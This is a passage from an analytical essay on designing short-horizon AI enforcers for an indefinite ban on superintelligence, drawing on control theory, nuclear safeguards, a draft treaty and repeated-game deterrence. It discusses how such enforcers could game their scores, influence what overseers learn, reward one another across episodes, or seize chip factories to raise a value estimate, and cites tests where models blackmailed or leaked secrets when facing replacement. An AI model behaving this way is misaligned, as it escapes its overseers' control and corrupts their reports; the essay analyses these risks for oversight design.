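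Control barrier functions are a way of stopping a system before it gets too close to the edge. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey the method, which engineers have used on cars, drones and walking robots. The designer chooses a function h that measures the safety margin, so that h is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. At every state, some available action must satisfy

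dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function and α(0) = 0. The margin can shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it reaches zero. Under some technical conditions, Ames and colleagues show that any sufficiently smooth controller that always obeys the inequality keeps the system in the set.

*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) uses a version for systems that move in steps. The test still covers only one step at a time, and requires the margin after each step to be at least γ times the margin before it, for every disturbance that could occur. Here γ is a fixed number above 0 and no greater than 1. If γ is 0.9, a margin of 10 can fall to 9, then 8.1, then 7.29, but it never reaches zero.

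A barrier function can also filter another controller's decisions. The controller proposes an action, and the filter replaces it with the closest action that satisfies the inequality. An AI could then do its ordinary enforcement work with a one-week objective, and the filter would change its choices only when they used up the margin too fast. The filter would still allow a slow drift towards the edge, so the designer has to decide how much margin to require, as with the smaller set in the example. The designer could also score each closing state with a graded value estimate instead of a yes or no.

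Ames and colleagues add that controllers of this kind bring the system back if noise or modelling errors push it slightly outside the set. This helps a robot that has stepped over a painted line, but not an enforcer whose set is the full safe set, because no action can reliably bring the world back from outside it. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Ames, 2016) shows that under disturbances the guarantee covers only a larger, relaxed version of the original set. The designer should therefore choose a set small enough that its relaxed version still fits inside the true safe set.

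### Planning to a safe stopping point

Engineers can often keep a system safe without knowing the whole safe set. In receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, a controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again from its new state. The important addition is a terminal constraint, which requires every plan to end in a region where a known fallback could keep the system indefinitely.

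Suppose the Mars rover from Harland and colleagues' example can stay at its base indefinitely. It could plan its next six hours so that the plan ends at the base, drive for one hour, and plan again. It can always find an acceptable new plan, because it can use the remaining five hours of the old one and add an hour of sitting at the base. The rover might never return to the base, since each new plan can postpone the return, but it will always be able to.

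*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the general version of this argument and refers readers to Mayne and colleagues' *Constrained model predictive control* (2000) for further analysis. Each new plan is the old plan without the step just taken, plus one step of the fallback at the end. The argument assumes an exact model and constraints that don't change. Disturbances, errors in estimating the current state, and calculations that stop before they finish need separate treatment.

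For enforcement, this suggests looking for a fallback that people understand well, such as a complete halt to large training runs while inspectors rebuild their capacity. The enforcer could allow more activity day to day as long as it could always impose the halt in time. It would also have to be able to maintain the halt. If governments would tolerate a halt for only three months, the plan would end in a state that couldn't last.

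A longer planning horizon can sometimes replace the terminal constraint. In the suppress-or-repair example, an enforcer without the table that planned two months ahead and replanned every month would also repair at stage 4 with no capacity. It would keep the ban forever from any state in the safe set. But showing that two months is enough requires much the same calculation that produces the table.

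### An empty, unknown or outdated safe set

There may be no safe set. Suppose a better method lets the forbidden project gain two stages a month instead of one, and everything else stays the same. The project then advances two stages during each repair, and the strongest possible suppression only cancels one month's progress. Even from stage 0 with full capacity, perfect play delays the breach only until the sixth month. *The method of characteristics revisited* shows a similar limit for continuous systems in a bounded region, where an empty safe set means there is a finite maximum time that any path can stay inside. No scoring rule could prevent the breach, even for an enforcer that cared about the next thousand years.

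More power might solve this. If a repair restored the capacity to 4 instead of 2, the enforcer could hold the faster project indefinitely by alternating repair and suppression. Neyman's night watchman improves itself partly for this sort of reason. But people also want limits on the enforcer's power, and these belong in K along with the ban. Every limit on surveillance or force rules out some states and actions, so a regime could have no safe set simply because people had good reasons to refuse the powers it would need. It would at least be useful to learn this before building such a regime.

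The set can also be hard to compute. The time needed to solve a safety game grows only as a polynomial in the number of positions, according to *Sparse Positional Strategies for Safety Games*, but the number of positions can be enormous. A hundred separate projects like the one in the example would have 18¹⁰⁰ combined states, or roughly 1 followed by 125 zeros. According to *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games*, finding a strategy may require searching the whole network of positions, which can be infeasible even though the finished strategy is easy to follow.

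A computer can't run the exact procedure on continuous quantities, because the procedure works with arbitrary sets of points. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) replaces the continuous space with a grid, and the result approaches the true safe set as the grid gets finer. At any particular resolution, however, the result may label unsafe states as safe. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) points out this problem in standard grid methods and offers a method that errs only on the side of caution. A race car also has well-understood equations of motion, whereas nobody has equations like that for the spread of a dangerous technique through the world's laboratories.

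The safe set can also be wrong about adversaries, because its guarantee covers only the replies the designer listed. Aubin's 2011 text uses "tyches" for disturbances that nobody controls and that show no statistical regularity, and it requires every possible evolution to stay within bounds. That is the right standard for an opponent who looks for the weakest point, but it also makes the safe set smaller, and probably empty if the designer includes every conceivable trick. Designers will be tempted to leave out the tricks that look far-fetched, which a clever violator would want to use.

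Finally, new technology can make a correct set out of date. If the project in the example suddenly speeds up to two stages a month, the enforcer that has been holding it at the edge will face a breach within two months, whatever it does. The enforcer with the tighter closing condition has until the fifth month, and could use that time to increase its capacity if somebody noticed the change and revised that condition. A short-horizon enforcer has no reason to look for such changes unless doing so counts towards the month's score.

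### Chance, and what "indefinitely" can mean

So far, each action has had a definite result, or the enforcer has had a response to every possible result. But real equipment also fails at random. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) shows that even then, an agent that wants the highest possible chance of staying safe over a given period can ignore the history and choose its actions based on the current state, though that chance may not be very high.

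If the chance of a breach is p each month, independently of other months, the chance of getting through n months without a breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. The earlier figures for a century came from this formula, and the table extends them to other periods. A rate of 0.00084% a month is about 1 in 120,000.

| Period | Chance of no breach at 0.1% a month | Chance of no breach at 0.00084% a month | Monthly rate needed for a 99% chance |
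|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 89% | 99.9% | 1 in 12,000 |
| 100 years | 30% | 99% | 1 in 120,000 |
| 1,000 years | 0.0006% | 90% | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 1 million years | Effectively zero | Effectively zero | 1 in 1.2 billion |

If the chance of failure at each step is a constant p above zero, eventual failure is certain, because the chance of surviving n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) gives a general theorem for cases where the risk varies with the state of the system. If the safe region is bounded, the chance of staying inside forever is zero from every starting point exactly when the region contains no absorbing set, meaning a part that the system never leaves once it has entered. Wu and colleagues prove a stronger version for continuous dynamics with independent shocks of limited size. They show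 that the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from some starting point if and only if the region contains a set that no possible sequence of shocks can push the system out of.

Even rare bad luck can therefore end a ban. Suppose the project in the suppress-or-repair example has a 1% chance each month of gaining an extra stage. The enforcer at the edge would lose the ban at the first such surprise, after about eight years on average. An enforcer that always held the project at the lowest stage it still could would survive three surprises and lose the ban at the fourth, after about 33 years on average. This margin makes the ban last four times as long but not forever, because the enforcer can't win back lost stages and a fourth surprise will eventually come.

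Small modelling errors also become decisive over an unlimited period. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) shows that a limit on the error in a single step doesn't in general give a limit on the error over an infinite future. A model with no monthly risk of failure and one with a monthly risk of one in a billion would make nearly identical predictions for the next fifty years, and no record of past performance could settle which was right. Yet the ban lasts forever in the first model and is certain to fail eventually in the second.

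The risk could instead fall over time. If it starts at 0.1% a month and halves every ten years, the total risk over all time is limited, and the chance that the ban never fails is about 79%. This resembles Finnveden and colleagues' suggestion that a dominant actor could use a few decades of stability to secure a few hundred years. A monthly closing condition could help lower the risk this way if the required margin or reliability rose on a schedule. The enforcer would then have to make improvements to pass each month's check, without knowing or caring what they were for. Whether enough improvements exist to keep halving the risk is an empirical question, and opponents will be improving too.

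For a real regime, "indefinitely" can mean that the ban has no scheduled end and that its chance of failing within a stated period is below a stated level, given stated assumptions about technology and opponents. It can't sensibly mean that the ban is certain to last forever. Somebody has to choose the period and the acceptable chance of failure. The estimate that Finnveden and colleagues cite for natural catastrophes, about 1 in 10,000 per century (about 1 in 12 million per month), gives a rough idea of how reliable the enforcer needs to be. An enforcer less likely to fail than that would no longer be the most likely reason for the ban to end.

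## Dividing inspection, interdiction and deterrence into episodes

The enforcer in the suppress-or-repair example had two possible actions. A real enforcer would have to find computer chips, monitor how people use them, stop forbidden projects, punish those responsible and keep governments from withdrawing. How well each job fits into a short episode depends mostly on how soon anyone can tell whether the enforcer did it well.

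### The jobs in a draft ban on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft treaty with fifteen articles. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council on which each has a veto, and a technical body would coordinate the daily work. The treaty has no AI enforcer, but an AI enforcing such a ban would have to do much the same jobs that the treaty assigns.

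The draft's main rules ban AI training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require American and Chinese inspectors on site to approve runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research that would make AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It has no end date, although Scher and colleagues want it to last only until people can develop superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, presents the inspections and dispute procedures as a way to avoid war, since a state that took the danger seriously might otherwise attack a rival's data centres.

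The table sorts the jobs by how soon good work shows.

| Job | Time limits in the draft | When good work shows |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect a suspicious site | Access within 24 hours | Days |
| Question a government about a possible breach | Acknowledgement in 36 hours, explanation in 5 days | Days |
| Monitor an approved training run | Approval before the run starts | Days to months |
| Keep track of chips | 14 days' notice of transfers, new register every 90 days | Months |
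| Stop a forbidden project | Action ends when the threat does | Days to months, but years for side effects |
| Sanction those responsible | None | Years, if ever |
| Revise the thresholds | Emergency changes lapse after 30 days without Council approval | Years |
| Keep members in | 12 months' notice of withdrawal, review every 3 years | Years |

The first four jobs suit episodes of a month or a few months, but only an inspection that finds a violation shows its worth immediately. An inspector who finds nothing may have visited an innocent site or missed something, and the report looks the same either way. The people in charge could plant harmless test violations, such as an undeclared rack of chips in a warehouse, and score inspectors on how many they find. They would then learn within the same week how well the inspectors had done, which might otherwise take years.

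This is harder for the last two jobs. When no country leaves in a given year, it is hard to tell whether skilled diplomacy or luck was responsible. As Scher and colleagues point out, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. Thresholds add another difficulty, because an enforcer scored on the number of breaches could improve its score at once by raising the limit. The draft gives the Executive Council the final say on thresholds, which seems sensible for an AI enforcer too. The Council would then have to do the long-range thinking.

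### When a check is early enough

A check can prevent a breach only if there is still time to act on what it finds. Suppose a violator starts a forbidden project at time 0 and will finish it after a lead time L. An inspector checks at time t, the report takes r to reach someone who can act, and stopping the project takes s. The check is useful only if

t + r + s ≤ L.

Suppose inspectors check once a month, reports take a month, and stopping a project takes another three months. Each check has an independent 50% chance of finding the project. With a lead time of 12 months, the checks in months 1 to 8 are early enough to stop it, and the chance that all eight miss it is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. With a lead time of 6 months, only the first two checks are early enough, and the chance that both miss it is 25%, which is 64 times as high.

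| Lead time | Useful checks | Chance that every useful check misses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0 | No useful checks |
| 5 months | 1 | 50% |
| 6 months | 2 | 25% |
| 9 months | 5 | 3% |
| 12 months | 8 | 0.4% |
| 10 years | 116 | Effectively zero |

For the six-month project, cutting the response time from three months to one would double the number of useful checks to four and reduce the chance of missing it to about 6%. Checking twice a month would do the same, if the extra checks were as good as the old ones. Better inspectors don't help with projects that take four months or less, because even a perfect inspector would report them too late.

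The 0.4% depends heavily on the checks being independent. If a violator has hidden a project somewhere inspectors never look, all eight checks will miss it. If one project in ten is hidden that well, the overall chance of a miss is about 10%, and more inspections would barely lower it. More kinds of evidence would help more, so Scher and colleagues combine inspections with sales records, electricity data, interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

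An inspector with a short horizon can do all of this, as long as somebody else estimates the lead time and sets the schedule.

### How fast a violator could train a forbidden model

Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of various sizes would take to reach the two training limits and set deadlines for finding the clusters once the treaty is in force.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² operations (approval needed) | Time to 10²⁴ operations (banned above this) | Deadline for registering the cluster |
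|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the very largest clusters, which are hard to hide, each deadline falls just before a cluster that started work on the first day could pass the upper limit on training. Building a superintelligence would presumably take much longer than passing that limit, which is slightly below the computing power used to train strong models by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The extra time is a safety margin, like the smaller set in the suppress-or-repair example, though nobody knows how many months long it is.

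If there is a one-month lag and a response takes three months, monthly checks could stop a run from passing the limit only on clusters of fewer than about 77 H100s, because larger clusters would pass it in under five months. The draft's 90-day chip register has a similar gap, since somebody could assemble 1,000 H100s the day after one update and pass the limit well before the next.

For larger clusters, the draft therefore relies on continuous monitoring, with inspectors on site, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power use and network traffic. Detection is then almost immediate, but somebody still has to respond. If a 1,000-chip cluster started a forbidden run, waiting five days for the government's explanation and another day for access would use up half of the 12 days available, even if the Executive Council agreed to an inspection instantly. At 10,000 chips, waiting for access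 alone could take 24 of the 28 hours. Only an automatic cut-off would be reliably fast enough. The draft allows for remote deactivation and requires operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify. An AI with a very short horizon could do this part of the job well, because it mostly requires reacting quickly.

Another option is to lengthen the lead time. Scher and colleagues considered a treaty that would destroy existing chips and close the supply chain, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. With a ten-year lead time and the same delays, even one check a year would give nine useful checks and a 0.2% chance of a miss, slightly better than monthly checks against a 12-month project. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they think strong verification and the political will to enforce the treaty would make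 up for the shorter warning. Keeping the chips avoids a one-time loss, but it requires faster and more reliable enforcement for as long as the treaty lasts.

Lead times also shrink. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 117 days to train on 100 H100s would take 39 days a year later and 13 days the year after that. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the requirement about sevenfold. The research restrictions are meant to slow this progress. If research continues despite them, an inspection schedule that was right at the start could be useless within two years, so maintaining the regime includes revising the schedule.

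### The nuclear inspectors' one-month goal

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has planned its inspections around lead times for decades. It starts from the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium.

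The agency then estimates the conversion time, the time a violator would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. This is 7 to 10 days for material already in metal form, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as oxides, and one to three months for material in spent fuel. The agency cautiously assumes that the violator has already built the necessary facilities, practised the process and made the non-nuclear parts. The estimates leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the device. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the agency's guidance that the time available for detection should roughly match the conversion time. The agency aims to detect a diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

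These figures don't satisfy the inequality. A government that diverts uranium oxide the day after a monthly inspection could have finished metal parts a week or more before the next one, and the inequality also includes time for a report and a response. The IAEA couldn't seize the material anyway. Its goal makes sense mainly as a way to make violators expect to be found out fairly soon, so the system depends on other governments being willing to act. It is a precedent for short, regular checks, but a much weaker one for prevention by inspection alone.

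It also depends on inspectors getting in. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, or about ten significant quantities. On 30 July the agency reminded Iran that verification was overdue. By November it called verification "long overdue" and reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the material at the bombed sites, meaning it could no longer connect its last measurements with what was there now. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that a year later inspectors had still not returned to any of those sites. They had also never seen another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that Iran had declared just before the attacks. The one-month goal for verification had gone unmet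 for seventeen months. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that a second war had begun in the meantime, with more strikes on nuclear facilities.

The strikes illustrate the problem with scoring interdiction over a short period. They destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, which presumably lengthened the time it would need to enrich more uranium, but they also ended most of the inspections that would show whether it was trying. People disagree about whether that was a good trade, but an enforcer scored each month on damage to forbidden facilities would make it every time. A better closing condition would require each episode to end with an up-to-date account of the dangerous material. A month without access for inspectors would then count as a failure, even if nobody had found anything wrong.

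### Slow projects and the need for a ledger

Someone could also steal the material a little at a time. The IAEA distinguishes an abrupt diversion, in which a whole significant quantity disappears at once, from a protracted one, in which small amounts add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, the agency has separate goals for the two (FDD 2017). Its timeliness goal calls for periodic checks for abrupt diversion during the year, and its quantity goal concerns the whole accounting period, usually a year.

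Suppose a plant manager removes 25 kg of uranium-235 over twelve months, or about 2.1 kg a month. If each month's measurement is typically off by 2 kg, a monthly shortfall of that size is unremarkable. Over the year, though, independent monthly errors would typically add up to only about 7 kg, far less than the 25 kg missing. An inspector who adds up the year's figures therefore has strong evidence of theft, while one who starts afresh every month will probably never raise the alarm.

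The same applies to chips that leave a data centre a few at a time as "broken", or to researchers who move one by one to the same obscure institute. A series of short episodes can catch such projects only if the inspector adds to a common ledger in each episode and reads it in the next. Its score should therefore depend on how accurate and complete its entries are, as well as on what it finds that month. The entries might also communicate other things to later episodes, which is a separate worry.

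### Why deterrence matters

Inspection and interdiction deal with violations after they start, while deterrence affects how many start. Suppose each attempt has a 0.4% chance of succeeding, as calculated earlier for a 12-month project under monthly checks. With one attempt every ten years, the chance that at least one succeeds within a century is about 4%. With ten attempts a year, it is about 98%. No realistic improvement in inspection would compensate if everyone kept attempting violations.

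Good inspection also reduces the penalty needed for deterrence. A violator who compares only the expected penalty and the expected gain won't start if the chance of getting caught, times the penalty, is greater than the chance of success, times the gain from finishing the project. With the six-month lead time, where 25% of projects get through, the penalty has to be more than a third of the gain. With the 12-month lead time, it only has to be more than about 0.4% of the gain. But some people may value superintelligence almost without limit, and no penalty would be large enough to deter them. Scher and colleagues want limited military strikes to be available as a last resort partly because of people who wrongly expect to benefit from a superintelligence.

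A short-horizon enforcer may have good reason to stop a project, because under a suitable closing condition it would lose points this month by letting the project run. But once the project has been shut down, punishing the government that funded it does nothing for this month's score. Sanctions use up money and goodwill now and help only if they later deter other governments, so an enforcer that is indifferent to the future has no reason of its own to impose them.

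### The chain-store game

Reinhard Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978) is the classic treatment of this problem. A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If the competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it enters, the chain can share the market, so that each gets 2, or start a price war, so that each gets 0.

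In the twentieth town, the chain has nobody left to frighten off, so it will share the market. Everyone can work this out, so what happens in the nineteenth town can't affect the twentieth, and the chain should share there as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all 20 competitors enter and the chain earns 40. Fighting the first few entrants to frighten off the rest seems the obvious strategy, and successful deterrence would have earned the chain up to 100. Selten accepted the logic for sharing, but said that in the chain's position he would fight anyway.

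Selten's backward argument needs a known last town. If the game has no end and sharing once would invite every later competitor in, fighting lowers the chain's payoff by 2 now and raises it by 3 in each later town. Fighting is then worthwhile if the chain's discount factor γ is above 0.4, which doesn't take much patience. A myopic chain, with γ at 0, treats every town as the last, so it shares every time even without the backward argument.

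A patient chain can deter competitors in Selten's game even though each of them acts only once. Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and Eric Maskin studied this combination in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (1990). The short-lived players do whatever is best for them in the current round, given what they expect the long-lived player to do. This limits what the long-lived player can achieve but doesn't rule out deterrence. If the chain is also short-lived, for instance because a new manager arrives in each town and cares only about that town, everyone plays each round as if it were the only one, so the competitors enter and the managers share the market with them. A series of one-month enforcers, each scored only on its own month's gains and losses, would be in the managers' position.

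Reputation gives a one-town manager no reason to fight. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Robert Wilson, 1982) showed that even a small suspicion that the chain enjoys price wars can make an ordinary chain fight in the early towns to keep the suspicion alive. But the ordinary chain does this for the sake of the later towns, which a one-town manager doesn't have to consider.

### Enforcers whose terms overlap

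Overlapping terms are more promising. In *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986), the economist Jacques Crémer considers an organisation that lasts forever although each member's career is short. Members in their last period have no reason to make an effort. Younger members do, because if they shirk, their colleagues will stop cooperating with them for the rest of their careers. There are always some younger members, so cooperation can continue indefinitely even if no one cares what happens after they retire.

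Suppose each AI inspector serves for two months, first as a junior and then as a senior. A junior loses 2 points if it carries out a punishment. As a senior, it can earn 3 points, but only if the new junior confirms from the records that it punished whoever it should have. The first junior will punish, because it gains 1 point overall. The new junior will confirm honestly, because the next one will check its work in the same way. Threats could remain credible for centuries even though no inspector looks more than two months ahead. The arrangement would fail if each inspector had a one-month objective, because the 3 points would arrive too late to count.

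Michihiro Kandori's *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (1992) generalises the idea. If players discount the future little enough, live long enough and overlap for long enough, they can sustain almost any pattern of payoffs in which each gets more than the minimum the others could force on them. That includes patterns that support deterrence, but the juniors could just as stably award points to seniors who had ignored violations. Overlapping terms can therefore support enforcement, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they would. Such enforcement also depends on AI instances rewarding and punishing one another across episodes, which their overseers might well want to prevent.

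### Rewarding the response itself

A simpler solution is to pay the enforcer for carrying out the prescribed response. In Selten's game, the owner could promise each one-town manager a bonus for starting a price war whenever a competitor enters. With a bonus of 3, fighting is worth 3 to the manager and sharing is worth 2, so the manager fights regardless of the effect on later towns. If competitors can see the contract and believe it, they stay out, and the owner never has to pay. The manager's threat is more credible than the farsighted chain's because backward induction cannot undermine it.

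The bonus has to be at least 2 to make the manager fight. If it is above 5, the manager earns more from a price war than from a quiet town, and will start hoping for competitors or even encouraging them. An AI enforcer whose score rose with every violation it punished would have the same reason to let violations begin. A fine for failing to respond avoids this. If the manager is fined 3 for sharing the market, sharing is worth −1, while fighting is worth 0 and a quiet town is still worth 5.

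So deterrence doesn't need a far-sighted enforcer, as long as somebody keeps the rule in force even when enforcing it hurts them. After a violation, the owner may well prefer to cancel the bonus and avoid the price war, and competitors who expect this will enter. Deterrence under a treaty similarly depends on whether governments would let the penalty go ahead against a country they trade with or fear.

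Much then depends on what happens if they can't agree. Under the draft, the Executive Council can call for sanctions, but its decisions need consensus, so a single member can block them. The United States or China could apparently also block a challenge inspection of its own territory. If the penalty applied automatically unless the Council agreed to waive it, the same consensus rule would strengthen the threat, because one firm member could keep the penalty in place. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked this way. UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions came back a month later, although Russia and China disputed their validity. More than a year after that, Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites.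 An automatic penalty is more believable, but it can still be too small to make a state admit inspectors.

The draft treats force differently, allowing any member to take Protective Actions, from cyberattacks to air strikes, against a state or group that is trying to build superintelligence. The actions must be necessary and proportionate, the member must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and the Executive Council reviews the action. But members are not required to act, so the draft relies on governments with long memories and long-term interests to decide that acting is worthwhile. An AI enforcer with a one-month objective and the same permission would usually not find acting worthwhile unless its score rewarded it.

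### Treaties built into AI agents

*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, proposes a technical way to make commitments of this kind believable. A state's AI agents would follow its instructions except where doing so would break a designated treaty. If this worked, other states wouldn't have to rely on the government's continuing good faith, and might accept less intrusive inspections. The idea fits a short horizon well because the constraint applies to each action separately, so the agent needs no long-term goal to obey it.

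Such an agent mostly offers restraint, such as refusing to help conceal a data centre. Punishment, however, requires it to act when its own government would rather let the matter drop. The article allows for treaties that compel action, and mentions mutual defence commitments as a possible use. But a government that would accept an AI that sometimes refuses orders might reject one that imposes sanctions when ordered not to.

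The proposal may help deterrence more by making it clearer who is responsible. One risk the article raises is that "henchmen", agents loyal to a government but indifferent to the law, might break a treaty without orders because doing so suits their government. Other states couldn't tell this apart from a deliberate breach, and the government could deny responsibility. If all of a state's agents were verifiably treaty-following, a breach would be harder to explain away, and there would be fewer cases where it was unclear whether an automatic penalty should apply.

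The difficulty is making the agents reliable. The article acknowledges that getting AI systems to obey any given set of constraints is hard, and cites tests in which leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they faced replacement or a change of goals, often disobeying direct orders. It also analyzes only agents that states deploy, but a violator could be a company. Other countries would need a way to check that a government was using the agents it had shown them.

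### Rigid rules and how to exploit them

A rule that rewards a fixed response also rewards it when the response is a mistake. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 sites in a country and 1% of them set off a false alarm each month, which makes ten false alarms a month. If each one triggered an automatic sanction, members would quickly leave the treaty. If each one triggered a challenge inspection, the country would reach the draft's limit of 20 a year within two months, and a violator could then start work with little risk of a surprise visit. A violator might set off the alarms deliberately. A third country could plant evidence to get its rival punished, and an enforcer rewarded for the prescribed response would have no reason to investigate who benefited.

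Violators can also learn from precise thresholds how much they can get away with. Somebody could buy chips in groups just below the 16-H100 limit and keep them at separate addresses. Scher and colleagues anticipate this, and their draft forbids members from splitting up clusters to avoid the limit, networking small groups of chips together, or rotating chips between sites to escape monitoring. It also restricts research on training methods that could use scattered chips. Opponents will still look for gaps that these clauses don't close.

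More discretion would reduce these problems but make enforcement less credible, because violators could hope for any exception the enforcer was able to make. A possible compromise is to make the timing of penalties automatic and let people decide their severity. The AI's score would depend on presenting a documented case within, say, ten days of an alarm, and a minimum penalty would begin by default. Governments could then increase the penalty, or lift it if they all agreed. A violator would expect to lose something but might still bargain over the rest. Ten days is too long for a cluster of several thousand chips, so the enforcer would still need authority to cut power to such clusters before hearing an explanation.

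## When an episode's success depends on what happens after it ends

A government can leave the draft superintelligence treaty by giving 12 months' notice. An enforcer with a one-month term could therefore bully a dozen governments, shut down several illegal clusters, and finish the month with no breaches and every member still in the treaty. If those governments all gave notice the next morning, the ban could collapse within about a year. The enforcer would still get a perfect score if it were judged only on whether the order was intact at the end of its term.

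Fines like the chain-store owner's would help only with mistakes that somebody had anticipated. A closing condition is more general, but it is only one of several ways to make a term's score reflect what comes afterwards.

### Four scoring rules

The people overseeing the enforcer could use any of these rules:

- **Count breaches.** Only breaches during the term affect the score.
- **Wait.** The overseers score the term later, when they can see how things turned out.
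- **Closing condition.** The term fails unless it leaves the world in an acceptable state.
- **Value estimate.** The overseers add a number for how well they expect things to go from the final state onwards.

Suppose an enforcer can spend its term in one of three ways. It can coast, doing only the urgent work; it can also maintain its equipment and its relations with governments; or it can do all of that and expand surveillance. The urgent work prevents any breach this term and earns 10 points. Maintenance subtracts 1 point for effort, and maintenance with expansion subtracts 2. The rules that count the next term give 100 points if it passes without a breach, or 1 point for each percentage point of the probability that it will.

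| | Coast | Maintain | Expand surveillance | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no breach next term | 90% | 98% | 99.5% | |
| Score if overseers count breaches | 10 | 9 | 8 | Coast |
| Average score if they wait one more term | 100 | 107 | 107.5 | Expand |
| Score with a closing condition of at least 97% | Fail | 9 | 8 | Maintain |
| Score with a value estimate | 100 | 107 | 107.5 | Expand |

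Waiting gives the same average scores as an accurate value estimate, but it lengthens the episode. The enforcer's incentives depend on what Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode, the time horizon that training directly pressures the model to care about. If the overseers wait a month before scoring a one-month term, that horizon is two months, even if they call the episode one month long. The enforcer then has a reason to influence anything in the second month that could affect its score, including what the overseers find out. The original problem also returns, because the order may be about to fail when the second month ends.

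Waiting is also a slow way to learn, because one term without a breach is almost no evidence of whether the risk was 2% or 0.5%. Telling those two rates apart with reasonable confidence would take more than 800 terms at each rate, or about 70 years of monthly terms.

A value estimate is available on the last day of the term, and nothing that happens afterwards can change the score. But somebody has to produce the estimate, and the enforcer's behaviour will depend on how they do it.

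### How a value estimate brings back the long view

With a value estimate, the score for an episode of n steps is

episode score = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ + V(sₙ),

where the r's are the rewards during the episode, sₙ is the final state, and V(sₙ) is the estimated value of everything that comes after it. If later rewards count for less, V needs the same discount, so the last term becomes γⁿV(sₙ) and the rewards shrink in the usual way.

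The mathematician Richard Bellman observed that if a plan is the best one available, then whatever its first steps lead to, the rest of it must be the best plan from there. Let V* be the exact long-run value of a state, meaning the highest return that any policy could expect from it. Leaving out the discount, Bellman's principle gives

V*(s₀) = max E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ + V*(sₙ)],

where E is the average over chance events and the maximum is over everything the agent could do in the next n steps. The left side is the best result for an agent that plans for the whole future. The right side is the best result for an agent that plans n steps and then receives V*. They are equal, so an agent that gets the highest possible score in every short episode also follows the best long-run policy.

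In the faulty sensor example, with γ at 0.9 per day, a repaired sensor is worth 40 points and a faulty one 36, because the best action is to repair it. In a one-day episode with this value estimate, ignoring the fault scores 3 + 0.9 × 36 = 35.4, while repairing it scores 0 + 0.9 × 40 = 36. The agent therefore repairs the sensor, although it would ignore the fault if only the day's inspections counted. The estimate has to be fairly accurate, because the agent would ignore the fault again if the overseers overrated the faulty sensor by just 2%, at 36.7.

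An exact value estimate solves the upkeep problem completely, but it also brings back the behaviour that short horizons were meant to prevent. Suppose the ban would be safer if the enforcer controlled every chip factory, and V measures only the safety of the ban. V is then higher if the enforcer has the factories, so it has a reason to seize them this month, even if it doesn't care what happens next month.

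The overseers could subtract points for unwanted power. They would then have to recognise its many forms, including influence over officials and control of information, and decide how much extra risk to the ban they would accept to avoid each one.

### Pass marks and graded scores

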